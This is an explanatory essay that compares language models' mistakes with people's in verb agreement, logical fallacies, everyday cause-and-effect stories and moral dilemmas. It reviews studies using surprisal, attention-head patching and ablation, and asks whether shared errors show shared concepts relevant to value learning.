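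Linzen and Leonard compared people's and networks' errors in more detail. They trained 40 networks of two sizes and tested them on the same sentence openings they had given people. Like people, the networks made more errors when the subject and the nearby noun differed in number, and they did worse when the subject was singular and the nearby noun plural than the reverse. But relative clauses slightly reduced people's errors while greatly increasing the networks', to as much as 30% in the smaller networks.

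A further experiment used openings such as "the bird that ate the worms near the trees". People's errors depended mainly on whether "worms", the noun closer to the subject, was plural. Making "trees" plural as well did not increase their errors. The networks' errors also depended mainly on "worms", although a plural "trees" did increase them.

Linzen and Leonard suspected that this had a different cause in the networks. "Worms" is closer to the subject, but it is also the object of the relative clause, and relative clauses had confused the networks before. So they moved the clause to the end, as in "the bird near the trees that eats the worms". If closeness to the subject were the cause, "trees" should now have been the stronger attractor. Instead, the networks ignored "trees", and their error rate more than doubled. The networks had apparently learned that relative clauses are usually short,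 and used this instead of working out where the clause ended.

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, examined how a recurrent network that predicts words keeps track of whether a subject is singular or plural. Only two of its 1,300 units carried this information across a long gap, one for singular subjects and one for plural. When the researchers switched off either unit, the network's accuracy on the corresponding subjects fell towards chance. Other units, which followed the structure of the sentence, partly controlled these two.

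Because so few units track the subject's number, a network should have trouble keeping track of two subjects at once. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) used this limit to predict human errors in Italian, a language in which 20 networks had developed similar units. In the Italian equivalent of "the son that the girl near the fathers loves avoids", the units store the number of "son" until "avoids", so the network can't reliably store the number of "girl" until "loves". If people use a similar mechanism, they should make more errors on the inner verb ("loves") than on the outer verb ("avoids"), even though the outer verb is further from its subject. They should also find the inner verb harder when a phrase like "near the fathers" comes before it.

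Lakretz and colleagues had 61 Italian students look for violations in such sentences. As predicted, the students made more errors on the inner verb when the two subjects differed in number. But the extra phrase did not significantly increase this effect, so the results did not confirm the other prediction. On the inner verbs of the longest sentences, the network was wrong more than half the time because it used the number of the outer subject, while people remained just above chance.

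The successful prediction is better evidence than a match noticed afterwards, because it came from a known mechanism and could easily have failed. But the shared mistakes could still come from the difficulty of the task, since nested clauses probably strain any system that reads words in order and has limited memory. Lakretz and colleagues also allow that the difference between people and networks may be in capacity, with people able to track two long-distance subjects and networks only one.

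The Italian networks also did better with a singular subject and plural attractor than with the reverse, whereas people generally find plural attractors more disruptive. So not every recurrent network acquires the asymmetry that Linzen and Leonard's English networks shared with people.

### Surprisal and the whole pattern

More recent studies mostly test models that predict the next word, and compare them with readers by means of surprisal. This is the negative logarithm of the probability a language model gives a word in its context:

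surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and halving the probability adds one bit. According to surprisal theory, each additional bit adds the same amount of reading time. By design, the theory doesn't specify how readers form their expectations. Even a perfect match between surprisal and reading times would therefore not show that a model and a person process sentences in the same way.

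*Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* measured the surprisal of verbs in the sentences from Wagers and colleagues. It used eleven base models with up to 4 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns. These models are small by current standards, but earlier work had found that mid-sized models predict human reading times better than larger ones.

The study tested all eight combinations of singular or plural subject, singular or plural attractor, and correct or incorrect verb. These form four pairs that differ only in the attractor. The table shows what happens at the verb when the attractor's number differs from the subject's. For contrast, it includes a hypothetical reader who expects every verb to agree with the nearest noun.

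| Subject and verb | People | Nearest-noun rule | Eleven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The slogan on the posters was" | No reliable effect | Harder | No effect in nine, slightly easier in two |
| "The slogan on the posters were" | Easier | Easier | Easier in all eleven |
| "The slogans on the poster were" | No reliable effect | Harder | No effect |
| "The slogans on the poster was" | No reliable effect | Easier | Easier in nine, but by much less |

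The comparisons in which people show no effect distinguish people from a reader who uses the nearest-noun rule. They also show that the models do not simply follow the nearest noun. The researchers couldn't have told people from such a reader if they had tested only "the slogan on the posters were".

In the one comparison where people show clear attraction, a plural attractor reduced the models' surprisal at the wrong verb, "were", by 2.4 bits, which makes the word about five times as probable. On average, its surprisal fell from 12.7 bits (a probability of about 1 in 6,800) to 10.4 bits (about 1 in 1,300). The correct verb, "was", remained about 30 times as probable as "were". People show a similar pattern, since they still slow down at the wrong verb, but less than they do without the plural attractor.

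Most models also showed some attraction with plural subjects, about 0.4 bits on average. This may not be a real disagreement with people, since Linzen and Leonard also found a weaker effect with plural subjects. The models therefore match people well on prepositional phrases. But the surprisals of different models were highly correlated, at 0.77 or more for every pair, so eleven matches are much weaker evidence than eleven independent ones would be.

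In object relative clauses, such as "the marines who the officer want to promote", people showed the same pattern as with prepositional phrases, but no model did. Most of the models, though not the three in the XGLM family, did show attraction when the subject was singular and the verb wrong, so a study of that condition alone would have reported another match between models and people. In the remaining comparisons, results often differed between models, sometimes even on whether the attractor made the verb easier or harder.

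Ten of the eleven models also made an error that neither theory of agreement attraction in humans predicts. They gave the correct verb "want" a lower surprisal in "the marine who the officers want to promote" than in the version with "marines". The singular "marine" should, if anything, make a plural verb harder to process.

The two Gemma models, which include the largest of the eleven, departed most from the human pattern. This counts against one possible explanation for the mismatch, that verbs like "want" are harder to predict than "was" and "were", which could make the models' probabilities unreliable. If that were the cause, larger models should do better. Training language may matter more than size, since the GPT models, trained mainly on English, came closest to the human pattern. It isn't known whether today's much larger models would do any better.

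### Memory and attention

Transformers have something like cue-based retrieval. At each word, an attention head compares a query with its records of earlier words and draws most heavily on the ones that match best. But the smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads, and so in effect runs 144 searches per word, whereas theories of human memory allow one or two. Timkey and Linzen therefore built a network with a single attention head.

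They tested it on sentences with attractors that matched the verb in number, meaning or both. The network showed both kinds of attraction, and the two effects added up, as they do in people. This suggests that retrieval errors can arise without anyone building in a list of cues. But when there was no attractor, the network gave the true subject only slightly more attention than the other noun, whereas people correctly rejected the verb 75% to 90% of the time.

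Ordinary GPT-2, with all its attention heads, also produced surprisals that followed the human judgments. A model therefore doesn't need a limited memory to match the human result on these sentences, so we can't infer from a match that it has one.

### How attraction develops during training

Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, repeatedly tested small transformers during training. At first the models preferred the more common verb form, choosing "is" over "are" regardless of the subject. They then began to match the verb to the noun just before it. This produced strong attraction, with accuracy rising when that noun had the same number as the subject and falling otherwise. After that, accuracy improved in every condition.

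So for part of their training, the models made the human mistake because they were using something close to the nearest-noun rule. Their errors at that point were a sign that they had not yet learned to rely on the subject, which people who make the same mistake generally have learned to do.

When the models began to match the verb to the preceding noun, they got worse on different sentences depending on the verb. With "is" and "are", accuracy fell sharply for singular subjects with plural attractors. With verbs such as "admire", whose plural form is more common in the training text, it fell for plural subjects with singular attractors. In both cases the models had earlier been right only because they preferred the more common form. The readers in Wagers and colleagues' study did not switch in this way, since they showed attraction with singular subjects for verbs like "want" too. When a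 model shares the human asymmetry on "is" and "are", the cause may therefore be the frequency of the two words rather than anything special about plurals.

Some transformers still rely heavily on nearby words after training. *Assessing the influence of attractor-verb distance on grammatical agreement in humans* (Zacharopoulos, Desbordes and Sablé-Meyer, 2023) compared sentences with the attractor immediately before the verb ("the writer who knows the happy young journalists climbs") to sentences with other words between them. People and two transformers made more errors when the attractor was next to the verb, but the models fell to near chance while people mostly overcame the interference.

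### Are the models copying our mistakes?

Copying is a more plausible explanation here than for distorted photographs, because people make these errors in writing. *Misinterpretations in agreement* notes that studies of real texts often find them, and that some dialects of English accept such mismatches. A model that predicted text perfectly would predict "were" after "the slogan on the posters" as often as writers use it.

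From this we can work out how common the error would have to be in the training text for copying to explain it. In the study of eleven models, the average surprisals imply that "were" should replace "was" about 0.7% of the time after "the slogan on the poster" and about 3% of the time after "the slogan on the posters". Copying could account for the whole effect if the training text contains errors at roughly those rates, but if it contains far fewer, the models must be getting the error from somewhere else. None of the studies of attraction described here counted the errors in its models' training text.

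Evidence from other languages can't settle the matter either. *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (Turk and Neu, 2026) examines syncretism, in which one word form has several grammatical functions. Syncretism strengthens attraction in English, German and Russian speakers but not in Turkish speakers. Measures taken from language models matched the human results in English, German and Turkish, and partly matched them in Russian. The match is impressive and includes the absence of an effect in Turkish, but text in each language presumably contains the errors its own speakers make, so models might produce the same differences by copying.

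A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one on a corpus with all attraction errors removed and the other on a corpus with the same number of random sentences removed. If both showed attraction, the first model must have produced the error from correct examples. If only the second did, copying would be the best explanation. A smaller effect in the first model would suggest that both causes contribute. Even if the first model showed attraction, this would not prove that it uses a human-like concept, since the nearest-noun rule also produces attraction without any errors to copy.

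Nobody seems to have run this test on a transformer that predicts words, but Linzen and Leonard came close with their recurrent networks. They left out of the training data any sentence in which the subject and verb disagreed, because such sentences were mistakes by Wikipedia's editors or by the software that identified the subjects. The networks still showed attraction, and more of it with singular subjects.

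This is good evidence that a network can acquire the basic error without copying it. A few errors may have slipped through if the software mistook an attractor for the subject, but they are unlikely to explain error rates of 24% to 30%. These same networks also reversed the human pattern for relative clauses, so although their errors looked human, the causes were different from those in people.

Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*, deleted every training sentence that their software identified as having a prepositional phrase attached to its subject, whether or not the verb was correct, and trained new models on the rest. On test sentences where such a phrase contained a noun that differed in number from the subject, accuracy fell from 82.1% to 74.2% for transformers and from 81.3% to 58.1%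 for recurrent networks, where guessing would score 50%.

The models made more errors when the filter removed nearly all examples of this kind, including the incorrect ones, from their training data. We wouldn't expect that if they were only copying errors from the data. But the filter also removed a great many correct examples, which probably matter more, so the result doesn't show what removing only the errors would do. It does show that transformers can learn much of the rule from other kinds of sentence.

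In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) estimated how strongly each training sentence supported a small transformer's preference for correct grammar. For agreement across a prepositional phrase, only about a third of the 60,000 most influential sentences had such a phrase between subject and verb. The researchers then retrained the model without the 60,000 most influential sentences that lacked this construction. This did more damage than removing 60,000 similar sentences at random or 60,000 sentences that contained the construction.

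This complicates the filtered-corpus test. If models learn the correct rule largely from other constructions, they may also learn to break it from errors in other constructions. A filter that removed only sentences like "the key to the cabinets were" might leave most of the relevant errors in the corpus. The filter would have to remove agreement errors of every kind, and nearby nouns would have to mislead the software that finds them less often than they mislead people.

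### From "subject" to "harm"

The best evidence that models have something like the concept of a subject is how often they get the verb right. They gave "was" about 30 times the probability of "were" even when a plural noun came between the subject and the verb, which they couldn't have done by matching the verb to the nearest noun. The mistakes show how a system finds the subject and what interferes. Models' mistakes resemble people's when the nearby noun is in a prepositional phrase, but not when it is in an object relative clause.

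Even a complete match would provide very little evidence about moral concepts. A model is trained on agreement in an enormous number of sentences, and the next word usually shows whether its prediction was right. Text offers no such regular correction for judgments about harm, and people disagree about many of them. The leading explanation of attraction is also specific to retrieving a noun from memory, and it isn't clear what the equivalent would be in a moral judgment. If a match on one kind of phrase doesn't extend to another kind that follows the same grammatical rule, there is little reason to expect it to extend to judgments about harm.

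## Reasoning: shared fallacies in logic and everyday cause and effect

To judge whether an action was harmful, a person has to work out what it caused. Shared mistakes in reasoning are therefore more relevant to value learning than shared mistakes with verbs. Researchers have looked for shared reasoning mistakes in logic problems, which have provably right answers, and in short stories about everyday cause and effect, like the one about the soup.

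### The ace and the queen

Suppose a hand of playing cards contains at least an ace and a queen, or else at least a king and a jack. It also contains an ace. Most people conclude that it contains a queen, but it might not, because a hand with an ace, a king and a jack also fits the description. Mascarenhas and Koralus (2015), in *Illusory inferences*, gave 120 people four problems of this form, and on each one between 90% and 94% drew the invalid conclusion. On control problems that didn't invite this mistake, only 13% or 14% drew an invalid conclusion.

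Mascarenhas and Koralus explain the mistake with the erotetic theory of reasoning ("erotetic" means "to do with questions"). According to the theory, people treat one statement as a question and the next as its answer. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023) apply it to the card problem in *Humans in Humans Out*. People treat the first statement as the question of whether the hand is ace-and-queen or king-and-jack, and "There is an ace" as the answer. They keep the possibility that best matches the answer, the ace-and-queen hand, and conclude that there is a queen.

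They would avoid the mistake if they first asked whether a king-and-jack hand might contain an ace too. That question splits the second possibility in two:

| Possibility | Without the extra question | With the extra question |
|---|---|---|
| Ace and queen | Kept | Kept |
| King and jack | Dropped | Split into the two below |
| King, jack and an ace | Never considered | Kept |
| King, jack and no ace | Never considered | Dropped |
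| Conclusion | There is a queen | There may or may not be a queen |

The same procedure also produces correct conclusions. Given "if there is an ace, there is a king", people consider a hand with both cards and a hand without an ace. When they learn that there is an ace, they keep the first possibility and rightly conclude that there is a king. Asking further questions wouldn't change that conclusion. So on this theory, people commit fallacies because they stop asking questions too early, not because they use a separate, faulty part of the mind.

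The theory also predicts that the order of the statements should matter, because "there is an ace" can't answer a question that nobody has raised yet. Mascarenhas and Koralus gave a second group of 120 people the same problems with the statements reversed, and the rate of false conclusions fell to between 81% and 84%. The drop is modest, but they argue that the main rival theory doesn't predict any drop. In that theory, people build mental models of the possibilities and match the second statement to them.

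### Testing models on new problems

In March 2023, Koralus and Wang-Maścianica gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 61 problems from a book on the theory. GPT-3 produced a fallacy that the theory predicts on 18% of the problems, GPT-3.5 on 33% and GPT-4 on 34%. All three models are now obsolete. Many of the problems are famous, and although the researchers reworded some of them, the models' training data could have included discussions of the problems and the usual wrong answers.

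In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) therefore used a program to generate 383 new problems. It picked logical statements at random from a small bank, altered them (such as by adding a property or a "not") and combined them until the theory predicted one definite but false conclusion. It then gave each problem one of twelve mostly imaginary settings, such as alchemy, where a problem might be about whether cosmic dust is transmuting or vital mercury is time-bending. Each prompt asked what followed and warned that the answer might be nothing.

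The 38 models answered in ordinary English, and another language model translated their answers into logical notation. Software then checked whether each conclusion followed from the statements and whether the theory predicted it. Richardson and colleagues were interested in the make-up of each model's errors:

fallacy rate = wrong answers that the theory predicts / all wrong answers

Models rated higher on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, tended to have higher fallacy rates, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03). This relationship is loose, accounting for only about 13% of the variation in rank. Among the 19 models whose training compute was known, the fallacy rate also rose with compute, with a rank correlation of 0.49.

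Accuracy, by contrast, had no relationship with the ratings, averaging 41% and ranging from 19% to 92%. The program had selected problems on which the theory's answer is wrong, so a model that reasoned exactly as the theory predicts would have scored zero. The prompts that Richardson and colleagues reproduce also included an instruction to answer immediately, which discourages the extra questions that would prevent the fallacy. Fallacies as a share of all answers didn't clearly rise with the ratings either, so the evidence is only that higher-rated models' errors were more often of the predicted kind.

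Reversing the order of the statements significantly reduced fallacies in 27 of the 38 models, as it does in people. Depending on the model, between 20% and 88% of the fallacies became correct answers, compared with a reduction of about a tenth in people. These percentages probably exaggerate the effect of order, because a model whose answers vary somewhat would lose some of its fallacies on any second attempt. In the example that Richardson and colleagues give, the reversed problem also had a different imaginary setting. The model got that problem right by replying that it could not definitely conclude anything, so a model can also escape a fallacy by becoming more cautious.

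A more serious limitation is that no people attempted the 383 problems. In one problem, the premises are that moon 2 is either visible to the naked eye or not, and that either asteroid B or moon 2 is visible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet concluded that moon 2 is visible, as the theory predicts. Perhaps most people would too, but they might ignore the first premise because it gives no information. Other problems involve five statements about invented materials, which people could easily lose track of. The theory has good support on simple card problems, but on problems like these, a model that agrees with the theory might not agree with people.

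### Does a new problem rule out copying?

Generated problems weaken the copying explanation because no one has published a wrong answer about whether cosmic dust is transmuting. But people presumably commit the same fallacy when they write about ordinary subjects, and a model could have learned it from that writing and applied it to alchemy. Richardson and colleagues mention a version of this explanation, that stronger models have trained on more human reasoning that contains fallacies.

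The theory also suggests, as Koralus and Wang-Maścianica argue, that a model could learn the fallacies without reading examples of them. If people use one procedure for good and bad inferences, a model that learns to imitate the good ones may acquire the whole procedure, including the part that produces errors. This matters for treating shared mistakes as evidence of human concepts, because a model that learned a fallacy only from correct reasoning would have come to reason somewhat as people do, rather than copying their mistakes.

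As with verb agreement, researchers could test this by training a small model on correct examples only, then giving it the ace-and-queen problem. Even if the model made the mistake, that wouldn't prove that it raises questions and answers them. In the moon problem, for example, "moon 2 is visible" appears in both statements. A model that repeats whatever appears twice in the problem would give the same wrong answer, and Richardson and colleagues report that models often fixate on repeated objects.

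Post-training is another possible cause, since training on human ratings might push models towards conclusions that people find natural. Chatbot Arena's ratings also come from human votes, so they might favour models that reason in ways voters find convincing. The correlation with training compute suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Richardson and colleagues don't claim to know the cause, which seems right since they looked only at the models' answers.

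### Soup, stew and compass directions

Studdiford and Lupyan tested people as well as models, and looked inside the models. Each of their 433 questions was a very short story with either the outcome or the cause left blank, and two options for filling it. They fell into eleven categories based on what a person needed to know to answer them. For example, if a painting is north of Ali and Ali turns around, the painting is still north of him. People often say it is now to the south, and they make this mistake more often with a painting than with a distant city.

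The table compares people with gemma-4-12b, a small Google model that predicted human accuracy better than any other model in the study. The model's score is positive when it favours the right answer and negative when it favours the wrong one.

| What the story is about | People's accuracy | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Action changes an object's state | 92% | 15.7 |
| Action leaves the state unchanged | 79% | 2.7 |
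| Action changes an object's position | 88% | 12.0 |
| Action leaves the position unchanged | 70% | −1.0 |
| In front, behind, left or right of something distant | 75% | 4.5 |
| In front, behind, left or right of something nearby | 67% | 1.3 |
| Compass direction of something distant | 64% | −2.5 |
| Compass direction of something nearby | 58% | −7.3 |

Across all eleven categories, with cause and outcome questions counted separately, the model's score correlated with human accuracy at 0.89. This is the best result among 46 models, so it may be partly due to chance, but the other models did poorly on broadly the same categories.

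A correlation between categories is still fairly weak evidence, because much of it could come from one crude habit, such as always expecting an action to have its usual effect. A system with this habit will be right when Ali pours water into a cup and wrong when he fills the sink next to it, which is enough to reproduce the first four rows. The habit doesn't explain why nearby objects are harder than distant ones. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that a distant object such as a city brings to mind a map, on which directions stay fixed, while a nearby one such as a painting brings to mind a room.

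To isolate the effect of such associations, they wrote six new stories, each in sixteen versions that differed only in the object. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people correctly answered that the coffee would get colder. With stew on the table instead, fewer than 1% answered correctly. People were also twice as likely to think that knocking over an empty teapot had made the table wet as to think the same of an empty jar. The model's scores on these 96 questions had a correlation of 0.40 with human accuracy, much lower than 0.89, and some of that correlation may come from differences between the six stories rather than between objects.

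Two simpler explanations, how common the phrases were and how probable the text was according to a much smaller model, didn't account for the match. Studdiford and Lupyan also checked whether some participants had let a chatbot answer for them. If so, some people should have resembled the models far more than others did, but there was no sign of two such groups.

### Patching and ablation

Studdiford and Lupyan then asked which parts of the model produced the match. They focused on attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier words. They called a head abstraction-sensitive if it responded to the relation that determines the right answer, such as "north of", and content-sensitive if it responded to content that should make no difference, such as whether the object is a painting or a vase.

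To tell them apart, they used patching, which replaces one component's activity with its activity from a different input. They started with a question such as the one about the painting to the north and measured how strongly the model preferred the right answer. They then wrote three versions with a different object, which leave the right answer unchanged, and three with a different direction, which change it. They ran the model on one of these versions and recorded the activity of a single head. Then they ran it on the original question again, replacing that head's activity with the recorded activity. Any change in the model's preference must come from that head, because everything else is the same.

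Suppose the model prefers the right answer by 2.0 points. With a head's activity from the vase version, the preference drops to 0.5, and with its activity from the "south" version it drops to 1.8. The head has a content score of 1.5 and an abstraction score of 0.2, so it is content-sensitive. Studdiford and Lupyan averaged such scores over all the questions and ranked the heads by the difference between the two. (To cover more models, they estimated the changes from each head's direct contribution to the answer, which agreed closely with what happened when they actually removed heads.)

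They first used the activity of the top-ranked heads to predict how many people would get a question right. Both kinds of head helped, but the content-sensitive ones gave better predictions. But a head's activity may predict human errors without causing the model's errors, so they next tried ablation, which means switching off part of a model to see what it causes. They set the output of the most content-sensitive heads to zero, adding more heads in steps, and recalculated the correlation between the model's preferences and human accuracy at each step. They did the same with the most abstraction-sensitive heads and with heads chosen at random.

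Removing content-sensitive heads quickly made the model less like people. In gemma-4-12b, the correlation was on average about 0.20 lower than after removing the same number of abstraction-sensitive heads, and 0.21 lower than after removing random ones. Across fifteen models, the differences were 0.14 and 0.12. Removing abstraction-sensitive heads reduced the resemblance no more than removing random heads did. The models encoded the abstract relations, but their resemblance to people evidently didn't depend much on the heads that encoded them.

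This is better evidence about the cause of a shared error than behaviour alone, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that removing content-sensitive heads also made the models less accurate. These heads tend to be in earlier layers, so removing them disrupts the later layers that use their output. A badly damaged model won't resemble people, whatever the damaged part did. Comparison with removing random heads only partly addresses this problem, because most random heads may matter less to the model in general.

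The other weakness is in the six stories where only the object changed. Content-sensitive heads predicted people's answers best there too, but that result was almost guaranteed. The relation is the same for coffee and stew, so a head that responds only to the relation can't explain why people treat the two differently. The original 433 questions are a fairer test because both relations and objects varied.

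If Studdiford and Lupyan are right, the models make the same mistakes as people because they use the same shortcuts, such as "stew plus stove means hot stew", and not because they share an abstract concept of heating. Such a shortcut still sorts cases and supports conclusions about them, so it is a shared concept in a loose sense, but a narrower one than the argument from shared mistakes needs. A person who misjudges the stew can think about where the pot is and correct the mistake, and would presumably want an AI system to act on the corrected judgment. A model with only the shortcut would be bad at predicting that correction, even though it predicted the mistake well.

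The experiment also provides no direct evidence of what happens in people's heads. Studdiford and Lupyan found content-sensitive mechanisms in models, observed that people make similar mistakes, and concluded that people rely heavily on pattern-matching too. This reverses the usual argument from shared mistakes, and the same objection applies, since people could reach the same answers in another way.

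### Are all of these really mistakes?

Some answers that the study counted as errors look like sensible readings of an unclear story. In one question, a bowling ball is close to Ali, and Ali throws it. The study counted "still close to Ali" as correct, presumably because bowling balls are heavy, but only about 10% of people chose it. In another, a wine glass on a table falls over, and 46% of people gave the expected answer that the wine spills on the table. The rest said the floor, which is also reasonable because spilled wine often ends up there.

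The soup and stew questions have a similar problem because they don't specify that the food is hot. The same story also appears with steak, chicken and fish, and a raw steak just out of the fridge gets warmer on a table. Readers also tend to assume that a writer mentions the stove for a reason. People cook stew on a stove but usually make coffee elsewhere, so it's natural to suppose that Ali is about to heat the stew. On that reading, the difference between coffee and stew comes from a reasonable guess about what the writer left out.

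The card fallacy has a similar problem. Picat and Mascarenhas (2022), in *Reasoning with linguistic alternatives under cognitive load*, describe accounts in which such fallacies come partly from how people usually interpret "or". Listeners often take a speaker to mean more than the literal words. If they take "an ace and a queen, or else a king and a jack" to mean that the hand has one pair and neither card from the other, then an ace does imply a queen, and the conclusion is valid. (Assuming only that the hand can't contain both pairs isn't enough, since a hand with an ace, a king and a jack has just one pair and no queen.) Picat and Mascarenhas point out that this can't explain every such fallacy. From "some pilot writes poems" and "John is a pilot", some people conclude that John writes poems, and a stronger reading of the first sentence wouldn't justify that.

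People tended to repeat their errors when retested, but that doesn't show which of these answers are real mistakes, because someone who had understood the story differently would also repeat their answer and defend it.

Even so, the ambiguity can't explain everything. No sensible reading puts a painting to the south of Ali because he has turned around. If models interpret unclear stories as people do, that is a real similarity, and a useful one for a system that has to follow instructions. But it would be evidence of shared conventions about how people tell stories, which a model could easily pick up from text, and would reveal little about how either models or people understand heat. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the questions are somewhat ambiguous. They could have asked a second group of people whether each scored answer was the only reasonable one, then repeated the comparison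 on the clear questions alone.

### Do better models make more human mistakes?

Richardson and colleagues found that better models' errors were more often human-like. Studdiford and Lupyan seem to have found the opposite. In their study, people answered 71% of questions correctly. GPT-5.2 answered 87% correctly and DeepSeek-R1 answered 90%, and both resembled people less than weaker models did. The most human-like model, gemma-4-12b, answered 61% correctly.

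The two results are compatible because they concern different quantities. Suppose people make typical mistakes on 30 of 100 questions, and two models take the same test:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong answers that are typical human mistakes | 10 | 5 |
| Share of the model's errors that are human-like | 20% | 50% |
| Share of the 30 human mistakes that the model makes | 33% | 17% |

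The stronger model's errors are more human-like, but it makes fewer of the mistakes that people make. Richardson and colleagues measured something like the third row. Studdiford and Lupyan's measure of overall resemblance is closer to the fourth row, and it falls when a model stops making people's mistakes, much as high accuracy limits κ. Richardson and colleagues' results don't match this example exactly, because the better models in their study made different types of errors but roughly the same number overall.

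The share of human-like errors can also rise without a model becoming more human, because better models make fewer arbitrary errors, such as contradicting themselves halfway through an answer. The errors that remain will tend to follow some rule, as the fallacies in the erotetic theory do. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found a similar trend in ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. The study described the wrong answers of people and two reasoning models as short computer programs. The better a model performed, the more often the program behind a wrong answer fitted at least part of the examples.

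Questions that are hard for people can also be hard for a model that answers them correctly. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it wrote more on questions that people tended to get wrong. This held even after Studdiford and Lupyan allowed for the type of question and for how another model had answered it. Comparing errors misses this resemblance, which may become more important as models make fewer errors. The common-difficulty explanation would also predict it, since almost any system that can adjust its effort should take longer on harder questions.

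The newest models Richardson and colleagues tested date from the spring of 2025, so it isn't clear whether the fallacy rate has kept rising. Current models may make so few errors on these problems that the rate would depend on a handful of answers.

### Humanity's First Exam

On a broader range of simple tasks, people and current models find different things hard. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that most people should find easy but that at least one of several leading models had got wrong. Some were in text, and others asked about a picture. Four people attempted each of 315 questions without tools, and 18 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, attempted the 136 that passed a quality check.

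People did worst on questions about mathematics and following procedures (76% correct) and on reasoning and language (77%), and best on what a picture shows (84%). The order was reversed for models, from 98% on mathematics and procedures down to 83% on pictures. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but among the categories where models were least accurate.

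The two sets of questions were different, so only the order of the categories is comparable. How Kelly and colleagues chose their questions may also have produced some of the reversal. They needed questions that a leading model would sometimes fail. Simple pictures were often enough to make a model fail, but in mathematics, where models are strong, the researchers probably needed fiddly questions that people get wrong too. In one text question, for example, three out of four people added or missed a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence. If the researchers had picked questions at random from a primary-school textbook, the correlation might well have been less negative.

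A comparison of individual questions supports the same conclusion and depends less on the choice of categories. Among the 136 final questions, models were right 89% of the time on those that all four people had solved and 93% on those that only three had solved. If human and model errors had a common source, the models should have done worse on the questions that one person missed. Four people per question give only a rough measure of difficulty, but the pattern held within three of the four broad types of question, and in the fourth the models made hardly any errors.

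The models did share mistakes with each other. Each question came with three close variants. In groups where at least three models failed a version, an average of 61% of the failed attempts were on a single version, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random version. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

People and models seem to share at least one kind of error on this exam. When a question asked about an event that never happened, three of four people named a real treaty. In about 8% of their wrong answers, models likewise accepted a false assumption or gave the textbook solution to a riddle whose key detail had changed. These mistakes resemble the ones about the stew because the answer fits a familiar pattern rather than the question. But nearly three-quarters of the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture, for instance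 by miscounting objects or following an arrow to the wrong place.

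## Moral dilemmas: biases towards inaction and towards answering no

Calling a moral judgment a mistake requires a standard of correctness. Grammar supplies one for verbs, and logic for card problems, but people disagree about what is right in a moral dilemma. A person and a model that both refuse to kill one patient to save five share an error only if killing the patient would have been right.

Psychologists usually avoid this problem by looking for inconsistency. They describe the same choice in two different wordings and count it as an error if the judgment changes. Someone who approves of a doctor's decision and, when asked separately, also opposes it must be wrong at least once, whichever answer is right. This test misses many errors because people can be consistently wrong, for example by always approving of cruelty.

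Omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from action worse than equal harm from inaction, is harder to classify as a mistake. For example, someone might let an operation go ahead because it is already scheduled, but not arrange the same operation for a patient in the same condition. If only outcomes matter, this is a mistake, because the risks and benefits are identical. But some moral theories hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so someone who accepts one may prefer inaction on principle. Whether a shared omission bias is a shared error therefore depends on which theory is correct. A bias towards answering "no" can't be defended this way, because no serious moral theory makes the right choice depend on which option "yes" refers to.

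### One dilemma in four wordings

Both biases can lead to the same answer, so researchers need several versions of a question to separate them. Suppose Maya discovers that her brother, who looks after their elderly mother, has been taking money from the mother's account. If Maya tells the bank, the thefts will stop, but her mother will lose her carer. In one version, Maya has written an email to the bank but not sent it. In the other, the email will go out tonight unless she cancels it. For each version, a researcher can ask either "Should Maya act?" or "Should Maya leave things alone?" The table shows how three simple respondents would answer.

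| Situation and question | Wants the bank to know | Prefers inaction | Always answers "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email unsent: "Should Maya send it?" | Yes | No | No |
| Email unsent: "Should Maya leave it unsent?" | No | Yes | No |
| Email due to go out: "Should Maya cancel it?" | No | No | No |
| Email due to go out: "Should Maya let it go?" | Yes | Yes | No |

All three answer "no" when asked whether Maya should cancel the email, so that question alone doesn't show why they answer that way. But each gives a different pattern of answers across the four questions.

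Real respondents show a mixture of these tendencies. Suppose a model answers "yes" to the four questions 20%, 50%, 10% and 60% of the time, in the order of the table. It then chooses inaction 80%, 50%, 90% and 60% of the time, or 70% on average. It also answers "no" 65% of the time and favours telling the bank 55% of the time, on average. Each average would be 50% without the corresponding tendency, so the model leans towards inaction by 20 percentage points, towards "no" by 15 and towards telling the bank by 5.

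If the researcher had asked only whether Maya should send the email and whether she should cancel it, "no" would have meant inaction both times. The model would have chosen inaction 85% of the time on average, and its 15-point bias towards "no" would have looked like omission bias.

### Chatbots compared with people

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, looked for both biases. In their first study, 285 people from a representative US sample and several chatbots responded to 22 dilemmas. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, which newer models have since replaced. Thirteen of the dilemmas set the greater good against a moral rule, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine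 set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought.

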